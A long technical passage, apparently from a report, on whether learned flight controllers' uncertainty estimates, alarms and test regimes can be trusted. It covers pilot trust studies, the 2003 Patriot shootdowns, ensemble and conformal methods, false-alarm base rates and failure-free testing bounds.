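Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed of the University of Colorado Boulder tested such reports in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022). In their online experiment, people guided a simulated robot through a grid and could switch at any time between steering it themselves and letting it steer. Some first received the robot's assessment of how well it would do. These reports brought people's reliance on the robot closer to its actual ability and improved their results, but only slightly raised the trust they expressed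 in questionnaires. This is the right pattern, because a good report should make people rely more on a capable robot and less on a poor one.

Steering through a grid on a home computer is very different from flying in combat. The participants could also take over the steering, whereas an F-22 pilot cannot fly a second jet by hand. The pilot can only cancel the jet's task, give it an easier one or send it away.

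McGuirl and Sarter ran a more realistic test in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (2006). Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw its current confidence, which changed during the flight. The pilots who saw the current confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working.

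Both groups had information about reliability, and the only difference was that one received a changing confidence report, so the study is good evidence that trained pilots can use such a report under pressure. It does not show that they could do so for several aircraft at once.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which operators managed several unmanned vehicles with help from a software agent. The agent recommended two plans for each mission, and its first choice was wrong in three missions out of eight. Operators used three displays. The simplest showed the plans, the second added the agent's reasons, and the fullest also showed predicted results and their uncertainty. Operators made better choices and trusted the agent more as the explanations became fuller, and neither their workload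 nor their response time increased.

That result weakens the objection that confidence reports would overload a busy operator. But the fullest display added predictions and uncertainty together, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much the uncertainty contributed. The operators were also managing vehicles from a desk, not while flying a fighter.

A confidence report must also make clear what might go wrong. Suppose the jet reports an 80% chance of completing an interception. The pilot will probably let it continue if failure means that the target escapes, but 80% is far too low if failure means that the jet may fire at a friendly aircraft. The pilot needs separate reports for the two risks, or a design in which the jet prompts the pilot to intervene only for the second.

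Even accurate reports can take up too much of a pilot's time. If each jet reports ten doubtful cases in a mission and the pilot needs five seconds to judge each one, two jets take up 100 seconds and eight take up nearly seven minutes. The reports will tend to arrive together, because an unexpected move by the enemy is likely to produce doubtful cases on all the jets at once.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

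During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries twice shot down friendly aircraft. On 23 March a Patriot hit a British Tornado as it returned to Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between these incidents, a US F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to it, damaging the radar but hurting nobody.

Patriot's software classified radar tracks using rules that engineers had written, not a learned controller, and it wrongly identified both aircraft as missiles. This history is still relevant to aircraft with learned controllers because the batteries' human crews had authority over the decision to fire, which is the protection that "appropriate levels of human judgment" is meant to provide.

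A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the system worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. This made some sense against a heavy missile attack, when people would react too slowly. But the Iraqis fired few missiles, and coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units. The task force estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very small chance of error per observation could lead to deaths.

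The British inquiry into the Tornado found several causes. The battery's rules for recognising radar-seeking missiles were too broad, the aircraft's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery lacked the communications to get a wider view of the air traffic. The battery's crew believed a missile was coming at them and had about a minute to decide.

A confidence report might have helped, but only if it had warned that a returning aircraft could match the software's rules and that the missing identification signal was weak evidence of an enemy. A score for how well the track matched would have been high, because the track fitted rules that the software had applied correctly. According to the inquiry, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had delayed firing, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. The crew could not know that,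 and if the track had been a real missile, the delay might have killed them.

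## Do uncertainty estimates hold in unfamiliar and hostile conditions?

A score for how well a track fitted the software's rules would not have warned the Patriot crews, and a learned controller's uncertainty estimate could fail similarly. The estimate matters most where training data are scarcest, but developers have checked it least there because they have few examples to check it against.

Optimists expect the uncertainty estimate to rise by itself when an aircraft enters unfamiliar or hostile conditions. *UNIQ* (2026), a method for training controllers from recorded data, relies on earlier findings that the members of an ensemble agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) uses disagreement between critics to detect conditions unlike those in training. Sceptics accept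 that disagreement often rises in unfamiliar conditions, but doubt that it rises reliably enough, or by the right amount, to be used to decide when a controller should give up control.

### How several critics can agree and all be wrong

Suppose five critics predict returns of 84, 85, 85, 85 and 86 for the left turn. The variance of these predictions is 0.4, so the epistemic measure is low. But the enemy has moved a radar since engineers built the simulator, and the turn's average return is now 40, about 45 lower than each critic predicted.

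Statisticians split a model's expected squared error into three parts:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Noise comes from chance in the world. Variance is the scatter among the models that training might have produced, and bias is the error that remains after averaging those models. Disagreement between critics can estimate only the variance. In the example, the variance is 0.4 and the squared bias is 2,025.

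Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that current estimates of epistemic uncertainty are incomplete because nobody can measure a model's bias without knowing the truth. They trained an ensemble of networks on artificial data from a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, with almost no noise, and is smooth but noisy on the right. The networks failed to learn the oscillations, but the ensemble wrongly counted the resulting errors as random noise, and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed low where the networks were most clearly wrong. On an aircraft, that mistake would defeat the plan of responding differently to the two kinds of uncertainty, because the controller would look for a less risky turn when it should hand over control.

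*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) is more favourable to ensembles. Ensembles capture the uncertainty from random choices in training, such as the starting weights, and this appeared to be the largest part of epistemic uncertainty in the paper's experiments. Jiménez and colleagues largely agree about what ensembles capture, but think the rest is too important to leave out. A part that is small on average can still be the one that matters on a particular flight, such as one past a radar missing from every critic's data.

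Gaps in shared data can cause this kind of false agreement. *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a case with a simulated hopping robot. The recorded data came largely from expert behaviour and were so narrow that the critics became overconfident outside them. A flight controller's critics may have a similar problem, because a controller that has found a good route collects little data about anything else.

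Critics can also influence each other during training. In Bryant and colleagues' method, every critic learns from a shared target that includes the average of all the critics' predictions. *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022) compared shared targets with independent ones, in which each critic learns only from its own predictions. In a toy problem, two kinds of shared target gave uncertainty estimates that looked about right. On harder problems, neither kind trained a successful policy, although the code differed from the independent version in only two lines. Those controllers learned from fixed recordings, whereas Bryant and colleagues' controller kept collecting new data in its simulator. New data can correct some errors, so shared targets may have done less harm in their case.

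Training each member of an ensemble separately does not guarantee that the members will behave differently. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examined ensembles of graph neural networks, which process data arranged as connected points. The members had different weights but behaved almost identically, and they still agreed when the data changed and their errors grew. The paper describes this as a sharp departure from the usual behaviour of deep ensembles, so the result may not apply to the simpler networks in most flight controllers.

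Aircraft developers should worry most about errors in the simulator, because training steers the policy toward them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy searches for the actions with the highest predicted return, so it can exploit places where a model overestimates that return. If a simulator gives the wing too much lift in tight turns, the policy will learn to make tight turns, and the critics will be trained on thousands that succeed. More training will bring the critics' estimates closer together without correcting the lift. Engineers could train each critic in a simulator with a different lift value, but the critics' disagreement would then reflect only the quantities that the engineers had thought to vary.

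### Ranking errors and sizing them

An uncertainty estimate can be useful without being calibrated if it rises with the error. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested for both calibration and this weaker property in a published ensemble of five networks that predicts the movement of a four-legged robot. The ensemble's developers use the networks' disagreement as a penalty during training to keep the policy away from states that the ensemble predicts badly.

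Over forecasts of 100 steps, or two seconds, the ensemble's disagreement ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. But the disagreement was far too small for the size of the errors. If errors follow a bell curve and the ensemble's spread is right, about 68% of them should fall within one standard deviation. Only 16% did after one step, and 4.6% over 100 steps.

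Singh traced part of the shortfall to the design. Each of the five networks shares 89% of its parameters with the others, so they can disagree only about information that the shared part passes on. The software also feeds the average of the five predictions back to all of them after each step, which stops their differences from accumulating. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions instead, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. In models he rebuilt himself, fully separate networks did better than networks with a shared part but still fell short of 68%.

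Rescaling the spread worked only partly. Singh fitted a separate correction for each forecast length on nine recordings and tested it on a tenth. Coverage within one standard deviation returned to about the right level, but at 100 steps only 84% of errors fell within two standard deviations, compared with the 95% expected from a bell curve. On recordings that were new to his own models, overall coverage at 100 steps was 67%, but only 72 of 180 separate checks were calibrated, because excess coverage in some offset a shortfall in others.

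This robot is not an aircraft, and the ensemble's developers did not claim that its spread was a calibrated interval. Still, the test counts against the optimistic view, because the spread was the wrong size even in familiar conditions. All the recordings came from one robot walking with one gait on flat ground. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) reports a related problem with another kind of learned model, whose predicted variance did not accurately represent randomness in the dynamics. Its developers added a separate ensemble to estimate the uncertainty.

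An alarm that compares current disagreement with past disagreement can still work when the disagreement is wrong in scale, but a controller that converts disagreement into a distance from terrain depends on the scale being right. If the software reports a spread of 5 metres and the actual errors are eight times larger, the aircraft will fly much too close to the terrain.

### Erratic commands and unsafe drone flights

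Singh compared uncertainty with prediction error, but an operator wants to know whether uncertainty warns of danger. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues, 2025) studied this in more than 5,000 simulated flights of a drone running PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, with its camera-based obstacle-avoidance software. A search program moved, turned and resized box-shaped obstacles to make the missions harder.

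The researchers defined uncertainty as hesitation that an observer could see in the commands, such as repeated changes of heading or a sudden departure from a sensible path. They did not measure a network's estimate of its own error. Three of them labelled 731 flights for safety and uncertainty, and settled disagreements by majority vote. They called a flight unsafe if the drone came within 1 metre of an obstacle, or within 3 metres on a path that looked likely to end in a collision.

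The 731 flights came from two sets. For the first, the search program searched for layouts that brought the drone close to obstacles and made its path vary between repeated runs. For the second, it searched only for close approaches to obstacles.

| | Danger and varied paths (189 flights) | Danger only (542 flights) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe flights | 25 | 138 |
| Unsafe flights with signs of uncertainty beforehand | 16 (64%) | 123 (89%) |
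| Unsafe flights without clear signs | 9 (36%) | 15 (11%) |
| Uncertain flights | 32 | 166 |
| Uncertain flights that stayed safe | 16 (50%) | 43 (26%) |

Hesitation was clearly related to danger, but the drone did not hesitate in between 11% and 36% of the unsafe flights. In those flights, it chose a bad path and followed it smoothly.

The two columns also show that a warning calibrated on one set of flights can be miscalibrated on another. In the second set, 74% of uncertain flights were unsafe, compared with 50% in the first. A developer who applied the 74% figure to the first set would have been badly overconfident in the warning, even though the two sets used the same drone, software and simulator and differed only in how the obstacles were chosen.

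Khatiri and colleagues then built an automatic detector. They trained a network to compress and reconstruct the heading commands of normal flights, so that a poor reconstruction indicated abnormal commands. The detector found 84% of the uncertain flights in the first set and 93% in the second. It found a smaller share of the unsafe flights, 52% and 87%. When the drone came within a metre of an obstacle, the first warning had come 42 to 50 seconds earlier on average, which would give a remote pilot ample time to act.

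The simulations had two fixed obstacles and no wind. They show that smooth, decisive flying can end in a crash, but they don't test whether critics would have disagreed before the crash.

### Changed dynamics and faulty sensors

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in LunarLander, a simple simulated task where a learned controller lands a spacecraft. One detector used ensemble disagreement, while others measured how far a state lay from the training data or how badly a learned model predicted the next state. Several detectors recognised corrupted sensor readings and abrupt changes of regime with high accuracy, but they were much worse at detecting delayed readings and changes in how the craft responded to commands.

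A delayed reading is hard to detect because it was correct a moment ago and still looks normal. If position readings arrive half a second late, an aircraft flying at 40 metres per second is 20 metres from its reported position.

Changes in the aircraft's response create a more basic problem for critics. The General Atomics measures depend only on the state and the proposed action. If the state does not include ice on the wing, the critics receive the same input with or without it and give the same uncertainty. Their uncertainty can change only after the ice has pushed the aircraft into an unusual attitude or speed. A monitor that compares the predicted response with the actual one could detect the change sooner, but only after the aircraft has begun to respond differently than predicted.

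Controllers that adapt in flight also need this kind of monitor. *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation* (2026) describes a quadcopter controller that adjusts to changing disturbances such as wind and payload. The controller does not handle disturbances outside its training range, and the paper suggests adding a separate detector for them.

### Conformal prediction

If a network's own uncertainty estimate is too large or too small, engineers can use a record of its past errors instead. Conformal prediction turns this record into a margin with a stated chance of containing the next error. For example, engineers could use it to set a margin that contains the error 90% of the time when a network predicts an aircraft's altitude two seconds ahead.

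1. They finish training the network and stop changing it.
2. They make 19 new flights and record one prediction error from each. In order of size, the errors are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 1.9, 2.2, 2.6, 3.1 and 4.8 metres.
3. They add one to the number of errors and multiply by the target, which gives 20 × 0.9 = 18. (They would round a fraction up.)
4. They take the 18th smallest error, 3.1 metres, as the margin. On the next flight, the software reports the predicted altitude plus or minus 3.1 metres.

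The method works if the flights are *exchangeable*, which means that the 20 errors, including the new one, were equally likely to occur in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank from smallest to largest, and the chance that it is among the smallest 18 is 18 in 20. With n past errors and a permitted miss rate of ε,

$$k = \lceil (1-\varepsilon)(n+1) \rceil, \qquad P(\text{new error} \le k\text{th smallest}) \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

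The guarantee doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve or the network to be good, though a poor network gets a wide margin. But the guarantee is an average over all flights, so the margin can fail often in a strong crosswind if it holds more often than necessary in calm air.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling*, Jang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) applied this method to a simulated aircraft steering a probe into a basket towed behind a tanker. The estimate of the basket's position relative to the probe can be wrong in three directions, so they used past errors to calculate a box around the estimate instead of a single margin.

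The controller allowed for the size of this box and for gusts and other variations in the approach. The probe passed through the centre of the basket in 45 of 50 runs, compared with 34 of 50 for a controller without either allowance. Conformal prediction has also been used in flight on a real aircraft. In *Neural Barriers* (2026), a 38-gram quadcopter flew figures of eight in a fan-driven wind of 7.6 metres per second, using a 90% bound on the errors of its learned model to help it avoid collisions.

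### When new flights differ from the calibration flights

Jang and colleagues note that the exchangeability assumption often fails in practice, although they report good coverage with the data they collected. The margin itself can make the assumption fail. If the controller changes the flight path to keep 3.1 metres away from a ridge, the aircraft flies through different air than it did on the 19 calibration flights, which followed the old path.

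*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) deals with this effect by dividing the possible states into small regions and calculating a wider margin for each. The method assumes errors change only slightly between neighbouring states. This assumption is reasonable for much of normal flight but fails near a stall, where a small increase in the angle of attack can abruptly change how the aircraft responds.

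Weather can break the assumption even if the controller behaves as before. Suppose stronger wind doubles every error in the example. The margin of 3.1 metres then covers only the errors that used to be 1.55 metres or less, which is 13 of the 19. Coverage falls from 90% to about 68%, but the software still reports 90%.

There is a version of the guarantee that allows for such changes:

$$P(\text{covered}) \ge 1-\varepsilon-\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i$$

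Each d_i is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the probabilities change if the new flight trades places with calibration flight i. When the flights are exchangeable, every d_i is zero. If every d_i were 0.3, the guarantee in the example would fall from 90% to 61.5%. Jang and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate this bound in practice, because it depends on the unknown probabilities of the new conditions.

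An enemy violates the assumption most severely, because an enemy does not choose conditions at random. One calibration flight had an error of 4.8 metres. If the enemy learns what caused that error and can recreate those conditions at will, the margin will fail every time.

### What the adaptive versions recover

Engineers can partly repair the guarantee if they know how the conditions have changed. If strong wind is five times as common in the new operation as in the calibration flights, they can give more weight to errors from windy flights. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that developers seldom manage this because the weights depend on the ratio of each condition's probability after the change to its probability before, which is very hard to estimate when many quantities describe the flight. Weighting also cannot help if the calibration flights included no strong wind.

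*Conformal Policy Control* avoids the estimate by setting and adjusting an upper limit on the ratio. This is a sensible way to control changes caused by a new policy, because developers decide how far it may depart from the old one, but they cannot limit changes caused by the weather or the enemy.

Another approach corrects the margin during the flight. According to *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025), adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, remains valid without exchangeability, even when conditions change over time in unknown ways. In a simplified version, the software widens the margin by 0.9 metres after every miss and narrows it by 0.1 metres after every success. The margin can stay level only if there are nine successes for each miss. It grows if misses become more frequent and shrinks if they become rarer, so over a long flight the miss rate settles near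 10% whatever the weather.

The method corrects the average miss rate over time but gives no protection at the moment conditions change. Suppose the wind shifts suddenly and the errors jump to 8 metres while the margin is 3.1 metres. The margin exceeds 8 metres only after six misses in a row. If the software checks one prediction a second, the margin is too small for about six seconds, and an aircraft close to terrain may crash in that time.

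The correction also requires the true outcome soon after each prediction. The aircraft can measure its altitude two seconds later, but it may never receive data showing whether a radar detected it. An enemy can also exploit the correction by doing nothing until the margin has shrunk, then acting suddenly.

### Deliberate deception of sensors

An enemy who feeds false information to the aircraft's sensors can time the error to do the most harm, whereas sensor faults happen regardless of what the aircraft is doing.

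An enemy can benefit by making a false situation look familiar, so that the alarm does not sound and the controller keeps flying. An enemy can also make harmless conditions look strange to the software, so that the alarm sounds and the controller gives up control. In the search for the ejected pilot, an enemy who could trigger an alarm that sends the aircraft home would end the rescue without firing a shot. Adjusting the alarm's sensitivity cannot solve both problems, because a less sensitive alarm is harder to trigger on purpose but easier to evade.

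Adding more critics gives little protection against a false sensor reading, since they all receive the same one. Comparing sensors that work on different physical principles helps more, because an enemy then has to falsify all their readings consistently. For example, the software can check a satellite position against one calculated from the aircraft's measured accelerations. The calculated position drifts over time, so a gradual shift in the false satellite position is harder to catch than a sudden jump.

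Experiments on uncertainty estimates have rarely included an opponent who learns. Mittag and colleagues used anomalies that follow fixed rules. Khatiri and colleagues came closer with a search program that moved obstacles, using the results of earlier flights to make later ones harder, but the program could not interfere with the drone's sensors. A detection rate from either experiment is weak evidence of how well the alarm would work against an enemy who watches it and tries again. Testers could still give a useful figure if they described the opponent. For example, they could report the share of attempts that the alarm caught when a named team had a month and stated equipment.

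### How many alarms would be true

Even without an adversary, an alarm with a high detection rate can be nearly useless if the danger is rare. Suppose one flight minute in 1,000 is beyond the controller's competence, and the alarm catches 95% of those minutes. Suppose also that the alarm uses the example limit from Krupani and colleagues, one standard deviation above normal. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of ordinary minutes exceed that limit, so the alarm would flag roughly 170 ordinary minutes for every dangerous one it catches.

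In 100,000 minutes of flight, 100 are beyond the controller's competence, and the alarm catches 95 of them. It also sounds in about 15,850 of the 99,900 ordinary minutes. The share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{95}{95+15{,}850} \approx 0.6\%$$

The operator would get an alarm about every six minutes, and more than 99 in 100 would be false.

Raising the limit reduces false alarms but misses more of the dangerous minutes. To calculate this trade-off, we can assume that scores in dangerous minutes follow a bell curve with the same width as the normal scores, but centred 2.65 standard deviations higher. This gives the 95% detection rate at the first limit.

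| Limit (standard deviations above normal) | Dangerous minutes caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 15,850 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 74 | 2,270 | 3% |
| 3 | 36 | 135 | 21% |
| 4 | 9 | 3 | 73% |

None of the limits in the table works well. A limit high enough to make most alarms true misses 91 of the 100 dangerous minutes. Improving the score would help far more than improving the limit. To catch 95% of dangerous minutes with half the alarms true, the scores for those minutes would have to be centred about 4.75 standard deviations above normal instead of 2.65.

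The bell curve may underestimate false alarms at the higher limits. If the scores followed an exponential curve, which has a longer upper tail, about 1.8% of ordinary minutes would lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, producing about 1,830 false alarms at the third limit instead of 135. Engineers can avoid guessing the curve's shape by using the conformal method to set the limit from recorded scores. This controls false alarms as long as ordinary flying stays the same, but it does not measure how many dangerous minutes the alarm will catch.

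The same calculation applies to Khatiri and colleagues' results. In their second set of flights, 74% of the detector's warnings were for flights that proved unsafe, but a quarter of the flights were unsafe because the researchers had sought out difficult layouts. The detector also gave warnings on about 10% of the safe flights. At that false-alarm rate, if only one flight in 1,000 were unsafe, fewer than 1% of the warnings would be correct.

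A larger share of alarms is true in combat, because the controller more often meets conditions beyond its competence. If this happens in one minute out of ten, and the alarm still catches 95% of those minutes, about 40% of alarms at the lowest limit are true. The alarm could then be well worth having over enemy territory, even if it would annoy a civil operator.

That improvement depends on the 95% detection rate, which the sceptics dispute. If shared errors cut the rate to 30% in combat, the chance that a minute without an alarm is dangerous would rise from about 0.7% to about 8.5%. The operator would hear fewer alarms and might take this as a good sign.

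### An experiment that would separate the two views

Optimists and sceptics make different predictions about failures in conditions the developers did not foresee, so a useful experiment has to produce many such failures. It should start with a finished controller, a fixed alarm limit and a written definition of failure. Singh recorded his decision rules in a dated log before collecting the data that tested them. Doing the same here would stop either side from changing the standard afterwards.

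An independent team would then choose the conditions without telling the developers. *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026) is a good model for the wind tests. Its simulated quadcopter trained in mean winds of 3 to 12 metres per second and then flew in winds of 13 to 15. The researchers compared controllers in pairs of flights with identical wind and sensor noise. The team would add changes in the aircraft's response, delayed readings and sensor faults, increasing each in small steps from familiar to extreme. Finally, an opposing group would try to cause failures without setting off the alarm, and would see the result of each attempt before making the next.

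During these flights the alarm should record its warnings without taking control, because if it took over, nobody would know whether the learned controller would have failed. This means letting aircraft crash, so most tests should be run in simulation, with fewer flights by cheap drones over empty ground. The simulator used for testing must differ from the one used in training, or it will have the same errors.

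The mix of test flights also affects how well calibrated a model appears. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026), a study of drone detectors, explains that when most test cases have the same answer, a model that is confident and usually right will look well calibrated even if its confidence is unreliable in the other cases. Testers should therefore report the detection rate separately for each type of condition. Before testing, they should calculate how many failures they need in each.

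Testers would fly the same tests with two ensembles of critics, one trained entirely in a single simulator and the other with each critic trained in a simulator built by a different group. They would also try simple alarms that need no critics, such as a limit on measured wind speed, because an elaborate estimate is justified only if it works better than these alarms.

If the optimists are right, the single-simulator ensemble will catch nearly as many failures in the hidden conditions as in familiar ones, at the same false-alarm rate. If the sceptics are right, many aircraft will crash while their critics closely agree, most often where the training simulator was wrong. The second ensemble would help to explain those crashes. If its critics disagree beforehand, the main problem is shared simulator errors, which developers can reduce by paying for several simulators. If its critics also agree,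 no practical number of critics is likely to help, and the warning will have to come from sensors and monitors outside the controller.

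## How much testing would be enough?

Anyone running that experiment, or deciding whether to let a learned controller fly, would have to decide how many test flights are enough. A controller that crashes on average three times in every 1,000 flights would still complete 1,000 simulated flights without a crash about 5% of the time. In a fleet that makes 1,000 flights a day, it would destroy about three aircraft a day.

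More simulated flights would reduce the uncertainty from a small sample. But the success rate would still be an average, which can hide a rare dangerous condition such as icing, and the simulator might leave out a hazard that real aircraft face.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a controller fails on any one flight with probability p, and the flights are independent, so that the result of one does not change the chances on another. The probability of n flights without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers choose n so that a controller with a failure rate of p would get through the whole test at most 5% of the time:

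$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. The same reasoning applies to failures per hour, with hours in place of flights.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free testing needed | Time for 100 aircraft flying day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 flights | 2,995 flights | Depends on flight length |
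| 1 in 10,000 hours | About 30,000 hours | 12 days |
| 1 in a million hours | About 3 million hours | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | About 3 billion hours | 3,400 years |

The 95% confidence level describes how reliably the test rejects inadequate controllers, not how likely a controller that passes is to be adequate. If 100 teams each submit a controller that fails on average once in 1,000 flights, and no one submits a better one, about five will pass even though all are inadequate.

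Controllers that are better than required can also fail the test. One that fails once in 10,000 flights, ten times better than required, still has about a one-in-four chance of at least one failure in 2,995 flights. Testers can allow one failure if they make about 4,740 flights, but they have to choose this in advance. A team that planned 2,995 flights, had one failure and then extended the test to 4,740 would pass a controller whose failure rate is exactly at the limit about 8% of the time instead of 5%.

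A team can easily run test flights that are not independent. Suppose it makes 3,000 flights over 30 days, and each day's weather determines whether that day's flights all succeed or all fail. The team then has only 30 independent trials, which rule out failure rates above about 10%. With 3,000 independent flights, the limit would be about 0.1%.

Some drone rules already use this bound. EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* (2022) sets a nominal 3,000 flight hours for operations at risk level III, where the operator should lose control no more than once in 1,000 hours. *GM1 Article 11 Annex E*, guidance from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), lists 30, 300, 3,000 and 30,000 failure-free hours for levels I to IV. The CAA considers the method infeasible above level V. The flights must represent the real operation and include tests at the limits of what the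 aircraft can do.

The CAA warns that flight hours do not allow an accurate analysis of some software-based systems, which need their own methods, such as development assurance or model checking. EASA also tells applicants to use an ASTM test standard, which ASTM (2020) intends for low-risk electric drones that stay near the ground and out of known icing. A learned controller could therefore complete its 3,000 hours and its applicant still have to give the authority other evidence.

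### Bayesian approval of landing controllers

Testers usually want to know the probability that a particular controller is good enough. A Bayesian calculation gives this probability if they state what they believed before the test. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) applies this method to a simulated vehicle that lands in two dimensions. A landing counted as safe only if the vehicle's position, speeds and pitch were within limits and both landing legs touched down.

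They required a controller to land safely at least 95% of the time. If s is its true probability of a safe landing, the starting belief, or *prior*, was that every value of s from 0 to 1 was equally likely. After S safe landings and F unsafe ones, the updated belief is

$$s \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1+S,\; 1+F), \qquad q = P(s \ge 0.95)$$

The beta distribution is a curve between 0 and 1 that becomes narrower as results accumulate. Jiang and Yang recalculated q after each landing. They approved the controller if q reached 0.95, rejected it if q fell to 0.05, and otherwise continued testing. They made no decision before 30 landings and stopped at 100.

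They tested one controller at ten stages of its training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and another at two stages of its training with SAC. The table compares their decisions with those of a simple rule that approves any controller with an observed success rate above 95%.

| Controller | Safe landings | Simple rule | q | Bayesian rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO after 2 million steps | 89.8% | Reject | 0.01 | Reject |
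| PPO after 7 million steps | 94.1% | Reject | 0.24 | Continue |
| PPO after 10 million steps | 95.7% | Approve | 0.57 | Continue |
| SAC after 2 million steps | 99.0% | Approve | 0.96 | Approve |

The most useful disagreement is over the final PPO controller. The simple rule would approve it, but the probability that it meets the requirement is only slightly above one half. Its q is the same as 96 safe landings in 100 would give. Even 98 in 100 would give a q of only about 0.89, which is too low to pass, so a controller that uses all 100 landings can fail at most one.

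The paper reports that the SAC controller received approval at landing 74, which is impossible under the stated rule. The rule grants approval at landing 58 if there have been no failures and at landing 92 if there has been one. The error does not affect the comparison in the table, but it makes the claimed saving in test flights less reliable.

Checking after every landing also gives a borderline controller two chances to pass. A controller that lands safely exactly 95% of the time would pass about 8% of such tests, and one that lands safely 99% of the time would pass about 79%. Jiang and Yang did not repeat their tests to measure how often the rule approves inadequate controllers, and leave this for later work. They also acknowledge that their simulated vehicle is much simpler than an aircraft and that q applies only to the conditions they simulated.

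### What the prior contributes

Before a controller has made any landings, Jiang and Yang's prior gives it a 5% chance of meeting the requirement. Approval then takes 58 landings without a failure, compared with 59 under the zero-failure bound, so the prior barely changes how much testing is needed.

A more confident prior can replace most of the test landings. Suppose an earlier version of the controller made 50 safe landings in a row, and its developer counts them as evidence about the new version. Eight safe landings by the new version would then raise q above 0.95. But if retraining made the new version crash on one landing in ten, it would still have a 43% chance of landing safely all eight times. Jiang and Yang's minimum of 30 landings would help, because such a controller would have only about a 4% chance of making 30 safe landings in a row.

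It is legitimate to base a prior on relevant experience, and ignoring that experience means flying more tests than necessary. But the calculation cannot show whether the experience is relevant. An assessor can check how much the result depends on the prior by repeating the calculation with a sceptical one. If the new result no longer supports approval, the original case relied on the developer's beliefs to make up for a lack of test evidence.

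### Why testing cannot show ultra-high reliability

For very low failure rates, even a moderately confident prior does not help much. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered software that has run for t₀ hours without failing. If testers start with no knowledge of its failure rate, then

$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

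After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the software has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and about one chance in 1,000 of running another million. Someone who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but will test for only 1,000, essentially has to believe the software is that reliable before testing begins.

The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour mission. Testers running ten copies continuously would wait about 114,000 years on average for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

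Both papers also considered whether developers could shorten the wait by fixing each fault they find and projecting the improvement forward. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, a command and control system, the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total test time rose almost twelvefold. Progress slows because frequent faults appear early and the remaining ones rarely cause errors. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extended the trend for one small program and found that the program would need 23 corrections to reach the target, and that finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

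These figures apply to *ultra-high* reliability, which Butler and Finelli define as less than one failure in ten million hours. Many drone operations have much looser targets, and 30,000 hours of testing is expensive but possible. Some drone operations must still meet the strictest figure. Where a navigation service keeps aircraft apart, EASA (2025) gives a target of one mid-air collision per billion flight hours, which applies to the whole operation, not the controller alone.

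Ashmore, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny that they proposed a fixed numerical limit. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can feasibly collect.

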